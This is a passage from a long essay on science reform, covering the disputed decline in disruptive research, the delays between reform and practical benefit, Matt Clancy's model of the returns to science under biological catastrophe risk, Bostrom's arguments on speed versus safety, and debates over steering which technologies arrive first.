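In autumn 2026 the dispute was unresolved, but the two sides were closer than their universities' press releases suggested. The title of the critics' paper says only that errors in the data "can partially drive" the measured decline, and Vincent Ginis, who led the work, doesn't say that science is becoming more groundbreaking. The original decline was probably exaggerated, though some of it may well be real. Reformers shouldn't treat it as proof that scientific institutions are failing.

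Even with perfect data, the disruption index might not measure innovation. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reanalysed figures from a recent *Science* article by Cui and colleagues and found that the countries with the highest share of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%). China came 66th, with 26.9%. Hardly anyone believes that this ranking reflects innovation. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that it reflects differences in citing habits, such as scientists in small research systems citing local work instead of well-known Western papers.

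The *Science* article matters for reform because it recommends a policy. Cui and colleagues found that scientists write fewer disruptive papers as they get older, and argued that America's abolition of mandatory retirement for academics in 1994 had slowed the renewal of ideas. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the effect was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when American papers cited work about three or four months older than British papers did. The average age of references has also been rising for decades in both countries. This is weak evidence for giving young scientists more money, though there may be good reasons to do so.

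If an agency rewarded scientists for high CD scores, they could raise their scores simply by listing fewer references. For now, reforms with a narrow aim, such as publishing negative results or deciding faster, are the easiest to evaluate.

### From proposal to policy

The first delay is getting a reform adopted. This can take only months once officials want the change. In December 2025, NSF asked for comments on what became X-Labs, and it opened the programme in May 2026. But Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques had proposed focused research organisations to the American government in 2020, so the idea took about six years to be adopted.

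Other cases took longer. The NSF's Office of Metascience came four years after Congress's 2022 instruction to the agency. GiveWell was recommending registered reports and similar remedies in 2012, 14 years before the White House made science reform a priority. A parapsychology journal had tried something close to registered reports in the 1970s, but the format was hardly used until *Cortex* adopted it in 2013.

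Funders also need time to learn from a reform and revise it. The OECD urged Austria in 2018 to support riskier research. The FWF started 1000 Ideas in 2019, and the evaluation appeared in April 2026. The FWF now promises to carry out the evaluation's recommendations step by step, if the budget for 2027 to 2029 allows. Trying, evaluating and improving the programme once will have taken at least eight years.

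A donor deciding today should count only the part of this delay that is still to come. That may be a few months if the donor funds an experiment that an agency has already agreed to run. A campaign for a policy that no agency supports could take a decade, and may never succeed.

### From policy to changed research

After a funder changes its rules, scientists still have to win the money, do the work and publish it. The British Academy's grants last up to two years, and the Academy says a three-year trial was too short to judge the research they produced. RoRI's *The Experimental Research Funder's Handbook* likewise warns funders that the effects of their methods on research take several years to appear.

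Registered reports changed the published record fairly quickly. Psychology had 71 of them by November 2018, five years after *Cortex* introduced the format, and their results were already obviously different from those of standard papers. In Austria, grant winners' work was measurably more novel about six years after the first call for proposals. Researchers in New Zealand had found nothing conclusive after nearly four years, but there were so few applicants that even ten years might not have been enough.

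A reasonable estimate is therefore that most funding reforms take three to seven years. This depends more on how long the research takes than on how efficiently the funding agency works. Fast grants can shorten the wait for money from a year to a few days, but researchers studying ageing in mice still have to wait for the mice to age.

### From research to use

The third delay is usually the longest, and reformers have the least control over it. The best-known estimate, for medicine, is 17 years. Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant found in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011) that several studies had reached similar averages even though they measured different things and used different start and end points, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

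Industry can be quicker. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms and found an average of about seven years between academic research and the first sale of a product that depended on it. But he counted only research from the previous 15 years, so the average leaves out ideas that took longer to become useful and understates the lag.

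The time from publication to use varies widely. Scientists published the gene-editing method CRISPR in 2012, and Britain approved the first treatment based on it 11 years later, in 2023. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by late 2019 Google was using a model built on it in its search engine. Software doesn't need clinical trials or a new factory, and Google already owned the search engine.

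Some economists think progress stalls at this last stage. Good Science Project's *Recent Metascience News/Links* highlights an essay in which Karthik Tadepalli argues that good ideas aren't getting much harder to find, and that the problem is bringing them to market. If so, a reform that produces better papers will do less good than its supporters hope unless someone also speeds up the trials, approvals and investment that follow.

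For a medical reform that still needs adopting, the three delays could total 20 to 40 years. That is a typical wait, and a few lucky discoveries will reach patients much sooner. The total may count some years twice, because some estimates of the 17-year lag start with the research itself. A reform already in place in a field like computing could produce benefits within five years.

### Fast reforms and slow ones

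Fast reforms are those that one organisation can make on its own, without first persuading a whole profession. A foundation can set up a grant programme that pays within weeks, a journal can start accepting registered reports, and a donor can found an institute without asking any university to change.

Changing who gets hired and promoted is much slower. A department that starts rewarding careful work over publication in famous journals still employs the people it chose under the old rules, often for decades. Its young scientists will also apply for jobs elsewhere, so they have good reason to keep trying to publish in famous journals until most other departments change too.

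Training takes just as long to show results. The average NIH lead investigator is about 51, so a student who learns better methods at 25 will reach that age about 26 years later. Better training may not work by itself, either. The neurobiologist Richard Born spent much of his career teaching graduate students to design sounder experiments. In *To Reform US Science Funding, Reward Curiosity, Talent, and Honesty*, he concludes that such efforts won't have the desired effect as long as grants and promotions reward positive findings whether or not they are true.

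A slow reform may still be more valuable, because changing what gets scientists hired affects nearly everything they do. But it's harder to test, because no one can randomly assign a profession's norms, and the results may not arrive until after the people who funded it have retired.

The times below are rough estimates of how long a reform takes, once adopted, to visibly change research. They don't include the further time before practical use.

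| Reform | Strength of evidence | Time to changed research |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports | Fairly strong on honest reporting, little on new discoveries | 1–5 years |
| Long, flexible grants to chosen scientists | Moderate: a large difference, but no random assignment | 5–10 years |
| Small anonymous grants for risky ideas | Limited: one detailed evaluation, in Austria | 2–6 years |
| Grant lotteries | Moderate on who applies, weak on the quality of research | 3–7 years |
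| Fast grants | Clear on speed, weak on quality | Months to 3 years |
| New institutes such as X-Labs | Too early to judge | 3–7 years |
| Shifting money to younger scientists | Weak where it relies on the CD index | 5–10 years |
| New hiring and promotion norms | Weak: mostly argument and experience | 10–20 years or more |
| Better training | Weak, and probably depends on changing incentives | 10–25 years |

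## How much is better science worth, and could it do harm?

In 2024, Matt Clancy, an economist who then ran the innovation policy grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained the case for such a programme on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. Suppose a funder could make all of it 10% more effective by spending $1 billion a year on better institutions. That would be worth as much as another $36 billion of research. If each dollar of research produces $70 of social value, the gain would be about $2.5 trillion a year, more than 2,000 times the cost.

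In his 1% argument for reforming the NIH, Karnofsky counted only the money saved. Clancy counts how research benefits people, so his estimate of what better science is worth is far larger.

Clancy estimated two of the inputs, the $360 billion the world spends on science and the $70 return on each dollar. He was "just making up numbers" for the other two, the 10% improvement and its $1 billion price. Nothing in the evidence on lotteries, long grants or registered reports shows that a billion dollars could improve all of science by 10%. But a much smaller improvement could still be worth the money. A billion dollars is about 0.28% of world spending on science, so spending it on reform does more good than adding it to research budgets if reform makes science more than 0.28% more effective. An improvement of 1% would return about $250 per dollar spent on reform.

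Clancy's argument depends on that multiplier because, as he told 80,000 Hours, a return of 70 to 1 falls below Open Philanthropy's threshold for a grant. The foundation wouldn't fund science in general, but it might fund changes to how science works.

### Where the $70 comes from

The $70 is a measure of wellbeing, not cash. Each dollar represents the benefit that someone earning $50,000 a year gets from one extra dollar. Because a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, the calculation treats equal percentage rises in income as equally good for everyone, which means that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. It also treats one year of healthy life as worth a 1% rise in income for 200 people for a year.

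*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) estimates how much wellbeing a year of science produces by imagining that science stops for a year. The idea comes from the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who imagined the same pause for all research and development. Few people would notice at first, because the next two decades of technology mostly depend on science that already exists. But the missing year's discoveries would come late, and so would the technologies built on them. Eventually people would be slightly poorer and less healthy than they would otherwise have been.

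American income per person has grown by about 2% a year. Clancy credits half of that to new technology and the rest to other changes, such as more people going to college. He then estimates how much technology depends on science. In a 1994 survey, research managers at large companies said that about 20% of their projects relied on public research. In 2018, 26% of patents cited a scientific paper, and the share rises to about 60% if patents that cite other science-based patents are included. Clancy assumes that a one-year pause in science would reduce growth from technology by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%, for one year, since inventors could still use existing science. Everyone would then be 0.25% poorer in every later year than they would have been without the pause.

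For health, he assumes that half of the gains in life expectancy come directly from science, and a little more comes indirectly because science makes countries richer. A lost year of science would then set health back by about seven months. This share has weaker support than the one for income. Studies of child deaths attribute 68% to 80% of the improvement to "technical progress", but that label covers whatever income, education and the number of doctors don't explain.

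The benefits also arrive very slowly. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in a rich country, and another 54 years for the technology to reach the average person in the world. He gets the second figure by measuring how far the world trails the leading countries. World life expectancy in 2019, for example, was about what the United States had reached in 1976. The 74-year total is much longer than the usual estimates for medical research, which cover only the time until the first patients benefit.

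The income part of the $70 is easy to check by hand. A 0.25% raise gives someone on $50,000 an extra $125 a year, and by Clancy's measure the same percentage does as much good for anyone else. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1 trillion a year, or $2.80 for each dollar the world spent on science in the year in question. The gain recurs every year after that, so the total depends on how much weight later years get.

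### Why distant benefits count for less

Clancy discounts the future because he can't tell whether a reform made today will still be helping people born later, not because he thinks they matter less. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a useful guide, for instance because AI transforms the economy or a nuclear war ends most research. After a change like that, he counts neither benefit nor harm from today's science.

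AI accounts for most of the 2%. Panelists for an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI gave probabilities from about 10% to about 45% that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043. Clancy's figure for AI, 1.6% a year, implies a 27.5% chance by then. He adds 0.3% for some other break in economic growth and 0.08% for human extinction from causes other than AI.

Even a 2% annual discount removes most of the value over a delay of 74 years, because the chance that the old trends last that long is 0.98^74, or about 22%. With that discount, the $2.80 a year adds up to about $31 for a population of 8 billion. Clancy's computer model assumes a larger population and gives $39. Better health adds $25 to Clancy's $39, and the interaction between health and income adds another $5, because an extra year of life is worth more when people are richer. The total is $69, which he rounds to $70.

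Clancy checked the model's result against his own life. The model implies that forty years of technical progress should have made his life 20% to 30% better than it would have been at the same age forty years earlier. He found this believable when he thought about working remotely from Iowa near his family, the hours that online shopping saves him, and people he knows who would have died without newer medicine. This is a fair check on how the model values technology in general, but it doesn't test how much of that technology needed new science.

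Clancy also built a simpler model that he could solve without a computer, and it gives $331 instead of $69. In the simpler model, a lost year of science permanently slows population growth, so much of the loss consists of people who are never born. In his preferred model, births stay at 130 million a year and health gains shrink over time. He has good reasons to prefer it, since it fits population forecasts better and depends less on the very distant future. Still, one assumption about population changes the answer almost fivefold, so $70 is a rough estimate.

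### The time of perils

Faster science could also bring dangerous inventions sooner. In one of Clancy's examples, reformers speed science up by 10%, so after ten years it is about a year ahead. A cheap method of genetic engineering that would have appeared in year ten appears in year nine. Anyone can order the parts, including someone who wants to start a pandemic. Advanced work in biology currently takes long training and usually a team, which keeps out most would-be attackers. Clancy expects AI to weaken that barrier by teaching people skills they once had to learn in a laboratory.

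He calls the period after such methods spread the time of perils. In his main model, it begins about 15 years from the start, around 2038, and adds a fixed amount, *d*, to everyone's yearly chance of dying. A one-year pause in science delays this period by a year, so a year of science adds one year of danger. People also face that danger before they get most of the benefits, because a new virus can spread around the world in weeks while a new technology takes decades.

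Clancy illustrates the trade-off with a family. A parent can pause science for one year. The time of perils will otherwise begin when the child is born, and the benefits of science will reach only the grandchild. Let *U* be the value of a whole life. If the child dies in the extra year of danger, the grandchild will never exist, so the expected cost is 2*dU*. The year of science would improve the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and by 0.261% through longer life. The parent should let science continue if:

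2*dU* < (0.125% + 0.261%) × *U*

This holds if *d* is below about 0.19%. A parent who also cares about great-grandchildren should accept a higher risk, up to about 0.26%, because two generations would benefit and three would be in danger.

### What the forecasters expected

Nobody can measure *d* from past events. Clancy derives it from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with about 170 participants. Half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events, and half were specialists in subjects such as biosecurity, AI and nuclear weapons. Participants answered 59 questions alone, discussed them within their own group, and then argued with the other group. They could change their forecasts at every stage.

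The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the rest, so they also paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

After months of argument, superforecasters and biosecurity specialists still disagreed about the risk from genetically engineered pathogens. The median superforecaster gave a 1.5% chance that such a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, and a 4% chance by 2100. The median biosecurity specialist gave 8% and 10.25%. They disagreed proportionally even more about extinction from such a pathogen by 2100, which the median superforecaster put at 0.01% and the median specialist at 1%.

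Clancy made several more assumptions to turn these answers into a yearly risk of death. He adjusted for the chance that AI or some other upheaval would come first, and assumed that the danger jumps on a single date rather than rising gradually. He also guessed that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of people would kill 2% on average, and that a worse one would kill 20%. This gives a *d* of 0.0021% for the superforecasters and 0.0385% for the specialists, about 18 times as high.

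The Economist estimates that excess deaths in 2021, during the Covid pandemic, came to about 0.1% of the world's population. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to one additional year like that every 48 years, and the specialists' figure to one every two and a half years.

Only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, and Clancy calls the forecasts weak evidence that a time of perils is coming. He uses them because he thinks no better estimates exist. The extinction figures deserve the least trust, since the organisers asked for them after the tournament and participants hadn't debated them as thoroughly.

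### Returns at different levels of risk

The table gives the return per dollar spent on science in the same units as the $70. The last column assumes that the danger will come whether or not science pauses.

| Extra yearly risk of death | Preferred model | Simpler model | Simpler model, danger can't be delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 331 | 331 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 68 | 326 | 330 |
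| 0.0385% (biosecurity specialists) | 48 | 239 | 305 |
| About 0.13% | 0 | 43 | 251 |

If the superforecasters are right, the danger takes away about $1 of every $69 of science's value. If the specialists are right, it takes away almost a third, which is a serious loss but still leaves a large return. In the preferred model, science stops being worthwhile if engineered diseases kill about 0.13% of people a year, more than three times the specialists' figure. That is a higher death rate than covid's in 2021, and it would continue every year for as long as the time of perils lasted. In the simpler model, the break-even point is slightly higher, at about 0.15%.

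The starting date of the time of perils makes little difference. If it begins next year instead of in 15 years, the simpler model's return under the specialists' forecast falls from 239 to 227.

It matters much more whether science can still affect when the danger begins. The knowledge needed to make a terrible virus may already be in published papers, and all that's missing may be an AI system good enough to guide a beginner through it. In that case, pausing science would not delay the danger, which removes the main objection to speeding science up. The returns to science would still fall as the risk rises, because people who die in a pandemic can't benefit from later discoveries, but would stay positive at any level of risk short of certain death. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of this scenario at about 50%, though he noted that he isn't a biologist.

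### The risk of extinction

These returns count deaths only from pandemics that humanity survives. Clancy discounts the future because he can't predict whether a reform will still be helping people in a thousand years. That reason doesn't apply to extinction, which is permanent, so extinction needs separate treatment. He asks how valuable the long-run future would have to be for a small added chance of losing it to outweigh the benefits of a year of science.

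His figures imply that a year of science is worth about 0.03 years, or 11 days, of the world's present wellbeing. The superforecasters' answers imply that each year in the time of perils carries a chance of extinction of about 1 in 625,000. The extra risk therefore outweighs the benefit if the long-run future is worth more than about 19,000 years of the world as it is now (625,000 × 0.03). The specialists' answers imply a risk of about 1 in 4,375, and the threshold falls to 95 years. With the simpler model's larger benefits, the thresholds are about 91,000 years using the superforecasters' answers and 470 years using the specialists'.

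Most people probably expect humanity to have more than a century of decent life ahead if it avoids disaster, so they should prefer the pause if they accept the specialists' forecasts and this version of the model. The superforecasters' threshold of 19,000 years is much harder to judge. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects a population of around 10 billion to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. That could fall on either side of the threshold, particularly if people become richer and each future year is worth more than a present one. Someone who sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance of humanity settling the galaxy might value the future so highly that almost any added risk of extinction would be too much.

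Discounting the far future can reverse the answer. Under the superforecasters' estimate, anyone who discounts future wellbeing by more than about 0.05% a year should still favour science. Under the specialists' estimate, the rate would have to exceed about 1.4%. American government guidance from 2023 recommended 1.1% for the longest-run decisions, so an official who followed it and accepted the specialists' estimate could prefer the pause.

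### Why Clancy still favours faster science

Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to expect less danger. Among the superforecasters, the best fifth of predictors put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Clancy thinks that predicting others' answers well is a sign of understanding the arguments. But people often assume that others share their views, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would tend to predict badly even if the estimate were right.

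He also suspects that some participants were gloomy in general. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. AI doesn't cause natural disasters, so temperament probably explains some of the difference. Gloomy people may be more likely to become specialists in catastrophe, while superforecasters regularly learn when they have been too optimistic or pessimistic.

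Clancy's evidence from track records is thin. In an earlier project, specialists forecast biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and one attack took place. Clancy admits that a second attack would have changed the comparison. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, raised the good objection that superforecasters earn their reputations on events that resemble the recent past, so they may miss very rare dangers.

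Clancy next argues that faster science might get humanity through the time of perils sooner. Suppose the danger is due in 10 years and a drug that cures almost any infection is due in 30. At double speed, the danger arrives in 5 years and the cure in 15, so people spend 10 years at risk instead of 20. Scientists can change direction quickly in a crisis, and about one new paper in 20 dealt with covid after May 2020, but the mRNA vaccines relied on decades of earlier research. If protection depends mainly on stockpiled masks and better monitoring, people might be safer with the extra years that slower science would give them to prepare. Clancy gives the argument for faster science a 50% chance of being right.

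He had also hoped that better science would make the time of perils less deadly by producing countermeasures faster. He assumed that an extra year's worth of progress would cut the new risk by 0.26%, about as much as it cuts ordinary risks of death. Under the specialists' forecast, this raised the value of science by only 6%. His time of perils lasts 50 years on average, so one more year means 2% more exposure to extinction risk. To make up for that, reform would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2%.

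Clancy combines these judgements into about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. For that to be the case, the specialists must be right (25%), science must still be able to affect when the danger starts (50%), and it must be unable to help humanity reach safety sooner (50%).

The loss in that 6% of cases could be enormous. A 6% chance of facing the specialists' 1-in-4,375 risk is roughly a 1-in-70,000 risk, which lowers the threshold for the value of the future from 19,000 years to about 2,000. Plenty of people would value the future at more than that. The calculation leaves out the cases in which faster science reduces the danger. Those might offset the loss, but nobody knows by how much.

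Clancy chooses not to do this calculation. He distrusts models that stray far from historical experience and regards his own as a set of thought experiments. That is sensible, but it means his confidence about extinction comes from his judgement and not from the model.

In practice, he would pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals. He compares this to a government encouraging economic growth while also subsidising renewable energy to limit climate change. While he was working on the paper, his programme assumed by default that a grant to speed up science might do harm, and it turned partly to social science, which few people expect terrorists to misuse. Afterwards it assumed that faster science was probably good, and asked Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team to look for exceptions. Not all of his colleagues came to share his confidence, but he told 80,000 Hours that most accepted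 combining faster science with work to reduce risks.

Clancy has revised the model to include the long delay before technologies spread around the world. In November 2024, The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released outside reviews by Gregory Lewis, *Evaluation 3 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024), and Mike Hinge, *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024). It released Clancy's *Authors’ response to Unjournal evaluations* (2024) in December.

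### What the model leaves out

The time of perils in this model includes only biological dangers. Clancy left out the dangers of advanced AI because companies, not universities, drive most progress in AI, so he doubted that reforming academic science would affect it much. He also assumes that a year of science has no effect on how well life goes after AI transforms the world, so his $70 excludes any effect earlier discoveries might have on the safety of that transition. The model therefore omits what matters most to someone who expects the transition soon and thinks that most of humanity's future depends on it.

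Clancy also values the extra science that reform would produce at the average for today's science. The additional discoveries could be worth less than average if scientists already pursue their best ideas, or more if grant panels reject the boldest ones. He counts only income and health, so any value in understanding the world for its own sake would add to his estimate.

For the choice between science reform and AI alignment, the 2% discount rate is probably the most important number in the model. It is based on a panel's views from 2023, and many people now expect transformative AI much sooner. Raising the rate to 5% a year cuts the income benefit worked out above from $31 per dollar to about $1.20. That overstates the drop, because the model assumes everyone waits 74 years, including people in rich countries who would benefit after about 20. But if the health benefits shrank in the same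 proportion, Clancy's hypothetical 10% improvement would return about 100 times its cost instead of 2,000, and a 1% improvement only about 10 times.

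## Does it matter more to speed science up or to steer it?

Clancy would pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, but a donor with a fixed budget has to decide how much to give to each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for putting nearly everything into lowering risk. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the premise that every delay in technological progress loses an enormous amount of value, which seems to favor speed instead.

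### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom imagined a civilisation spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people. Assuming a life lasts about a century, each century of delay would prevent 10^23 lives, or more than ten trillion for each second. The figure is higher for minds running on computers. The machines around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38.

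Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because people can change the date of space settlement by only years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the settled period lasts a billion years and each year is equally good. A year's delay loses a billionth of the total. Extinction loses all of it, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the total, or as much as avoiding ten million years of delay.

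By the same arithmetic, bringing everything forward by one year justifies an extra extinction risk of at most one in a billion. Even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from an extra year of biological danger, 1 in 625,000, is 1,600 times that limit.

Bostrom's argument only works if people who don't exist yet count about as much as people alive now and the discount rate is very low. He says some discounting would leave his conclusion intact, but an ordinary rate would not. At 2% a year, a one-year delay reduces the future's value by 2%, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies only six months of delay. The argument also requires that someone can change the risk, and that faster progress isn't the best way to lower it.

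Bostrom accepted that people who care only about those already alive could reasonably disagree. Extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He considered this a huge loss, but comparable to the losses from poverty and disease. Someone who cares only about the living might also want to hurry, to have a better chance of getting new medicine in time to greatly lengthen their own life.

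He has since worked out that possibility for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence's medicine, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, a launch raises life expectancy when:

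(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, or below 33% if the medicine added only 20 years. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom left future generations out of the calculation, so he hasn't retracted his earlier argument. The advice changes almost completely depending on whether possible future people count.

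### The progress-studies answer

Progress studies is a movement of technologists, economists and writers who want to understand where material progress came from and keep it going. Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, compares humanity to passengers in a car. People in progress studies and effective altruists agree that the trip is good, and that going faster would be better if nobody crashes. Effective altruists who worry about extinction want better steering before anyone accelerates. People in progress studies think the car is already slowing down and want to fix that first. Other passengers are shouting to stop or turn around, and Crawford thinks effective altruists pay them too little attention.

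The two movements mostly agree about the past. Both consider the industrial revolution one of the best things that ever happened to people. Effective altruists consider the invention of the hydrogen bomb similarly important, because it gave humanity a way to destroy itself.

In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), a conversation with Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, Crawford said that progress enthusiasts often refuse to give a probability of AI catastrophe because too much about it is unknown. Collier agreed that such numbers can look more rigorous than they are. But she said that most worries about AI concern existing technology and how it might develop over the next few years or decades, so people can say something useful about them. For donors, Collier's argument is stronger, because a donor who declines to estimate the risk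 still has to choose a grant, and that choice implies some view of how large the risk is.

Crawford's stronger point is that progress may be fragile. Most inventive periods in history were short, and the industrial revolution was the first to keep accelerating. He believes progress has slowed over the past 50 years, partly because of public hostility to technology. Effective altruists tend to assume technology will keep advancing almost whatever anyone does. The disputed data on disruptive papers can't settle whether science has slowed, and a slowdown wouldn't show that progress was about to stop.

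Stagnation could also be dangerous. Clancy describes a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones in which people care more about safety as they get richer, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives while survival matters as much as ever. Medical research has taken a growing share of research spending, which fits the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this idea in 2020 with a model in which a larger economy creates more danger each year, but faster growth lets people become rich enough sooner to spend heavily on protection. Suppose faster growth raises the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.15% but shortens the dangerous period from 100 years to 60. The total risk falls from about 9.5% to 8.6%. If the period shortened only to 80 years, the total risk would rise to 11.3%, so the case for growth depends on numbers that nobody knows.

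The answer also depends on how long civilisation will last. An economy growing at 3% a year for 500 years ends up about 130 times as large as one growing at 2%. If civilisation has only a few centuries left, as Tyler Cowen suspects, little could matter more than the growth rate. But growth can't continue at such rates for long. After 10,000 years at 2%, the economy would be 10^86 times its present size, and our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. If civilisation lasts for millions of years, faster growth today mainly means reaching the same limit sooner.

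Moral philosophy explains some of the remaining disagreement. Crawford says he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist, and wants to enjoy a world of progress with the people he cares about. So he doesn't accept that a vast number of possible lives should decide the question. He also doubts that anyone can predict the distant future, let alone control it.

In practice the two sides often want the same things. For example, effective altruists want far-UVC lamps, which kill germs in the air, for the next pandemic, and progress enthusiasts want them because ordinary colds and flu keep so many people off work. They disagree more about regulation. Crawford supports thorough testing of AI models before release, but opposes licences for training them and any agency that would have to approve each one.

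### Developing protection first

Collier thinks Crawford's contrast between more and less progress leaves out differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Bostrom coined the term in 2002. He doubted that governments could permanently ban anything with large commercial value, but thought they could influence which technologies arrive first.

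Suppose a cheap way to engineer viruses and a good defence against them are both ten years away. Delaying the first by two years and bringing the second forward by two would give people four years to deploy the defence before the danger arrives. If general science reform brings both forward to year eight, people get the defence earlier but still have no time to deploy it before the danger arrives. Collier's example of steering is the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose projects include securing machines that make DNA and monitoring wastewater for new viruses.

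Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have held back some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, even without a law against them.

Nielsen's bigger worry is that people can't agree on what counts as protective. A missile shield defends a country, but might also tempt that country to attack first, since it would have less fear of retaliation. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or give a company influence over their thoughts. Even vaccines could help an attacker who immunised his own side before releasing a disease.

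Bostrom's original list shows how quickly such judgements can change. In 2002 he recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against tiny self-replicating robots. Few people worried about AI risk would now call that a safety measure. Nielsen still sees some clear cases, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. For everything else, he wants funders to keep checking their judgements and to consult independent people with different backgrounds. That is sensible, but it makes the idea less useful as a simple rule for choosing grants.

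Protective technology may also be too weak to rely on alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about giving everyone powerful AI and trusting in better defences, because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some weapons may be much easier to use than to stop. But a grant that halves the danger from one kind of weapon is still valuable.

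### Changing which questions science asks

Most metascience is about how quickly and reliably scientists answer questions. Some effective altruists think it matters more to change which questions scientists ask, since a reproducible answer to a trivial question is still trivial. 80,000 Hours leans toward this view.

Steering science might do more good than speeding it up. In an invented example, an agency spends $500 million on questions that return $10 of benefit per dollar and $500 million on questions that return $1, for a total benefit of $5.5 billion. Making all its research 10% more effective would add $550 million. Moving $100 million from the less valuable questions to the more valuable ones would add $900 million, provided the more valuable ones don't run out. However, it is hard to tell which questions are more valuable.

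Health research is probably the easiest place to start. A national funder could give more weight to diseases that kill many people worldwide and less to those that mostly affect its own citizens. The neglect of vaccines for Strep A suggests the gains could be large. Funders could also publish maps of what researchers already know and are studying, or add patients and other non-specialists to review panels. The philosopher Philip Kitcher goes further and proposes that representative groups of citizens learn enough about the science to help set priorities.

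Metascientists have mostly avoided the question of how to steer science, which makes it more neglected than replication or peer review. They can favour accurate results without arguing over whose needs matter most. Reformers who want to change which questions scientists study must argue over that, and many scientists will see such a change as a threat to their freedom. The American dispute over political interference shows why they might be right. A minister with the power to steer research could use it to favour an industry or suppress an inconvenient field.

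Many reforms can't be limited to good research questions. 80,000 Hours asked Clancy why his programme didn't fund only the safe parts of science, and he gave the example of immigration. A visa for talented scientists admits people who will develop vaccines and people who will make viruses more dangerous. Congress isn't going to make each visa depend on a research proposal. Clancy's colleagues do choose between individual projects in biosecurity and AI, but he thinks giving up every reform that can't be targeted would waste a lot of value.

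### Is science too unpredictable to steer?

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought that steering would fail. In 1955 he wrote that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", meaning harmful techniques from useful ones. In his experience, even military secrecy kept dangerous knowledge separate for only about five years. He expected any official division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years.

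Plenty of later history supports him. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that computer games created demand for cheap chips that do many calculations at once, while other people were putting the world's text online. Together, these gave developers what they needed to build large language models. Neither had looked dangerous, so a funder who wanted to slow AI down in 1995 would probably not have started with video games.

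But scientists can sometimes see danger well in advance. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission. In 2024 a large group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of these scientists had been working towards such organisms and publicly gave up that work.

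Steering makes most sense for technologies close to use, because their effects are easier to predict. A funder can tell that a cheaper virus detector will mainly help to detect viruses, but nobody can say what a new result in quantum physics will lead to in 50 years. Clancy notes that short AI timelines make steering more attractive, because delaying a dangerous technology by several years could then be very valuable. Von Neumann doubted that the good and bad in science could be kept apart for long, but he thought it was possible for a few years.

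When people can't predict a technology's effects, they can also proceed slowly enough to learn about them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology whose use nobody can undo. People learn how dangerous it is by using it more or by waiting, but waiting postpones the benefits. A regulator who limits its spread today can still stop it later if the evidence is bad. This approach fits an AI company's decision about when to release a model better than it fits basic science, where a regulator wouldn't know what to limit.

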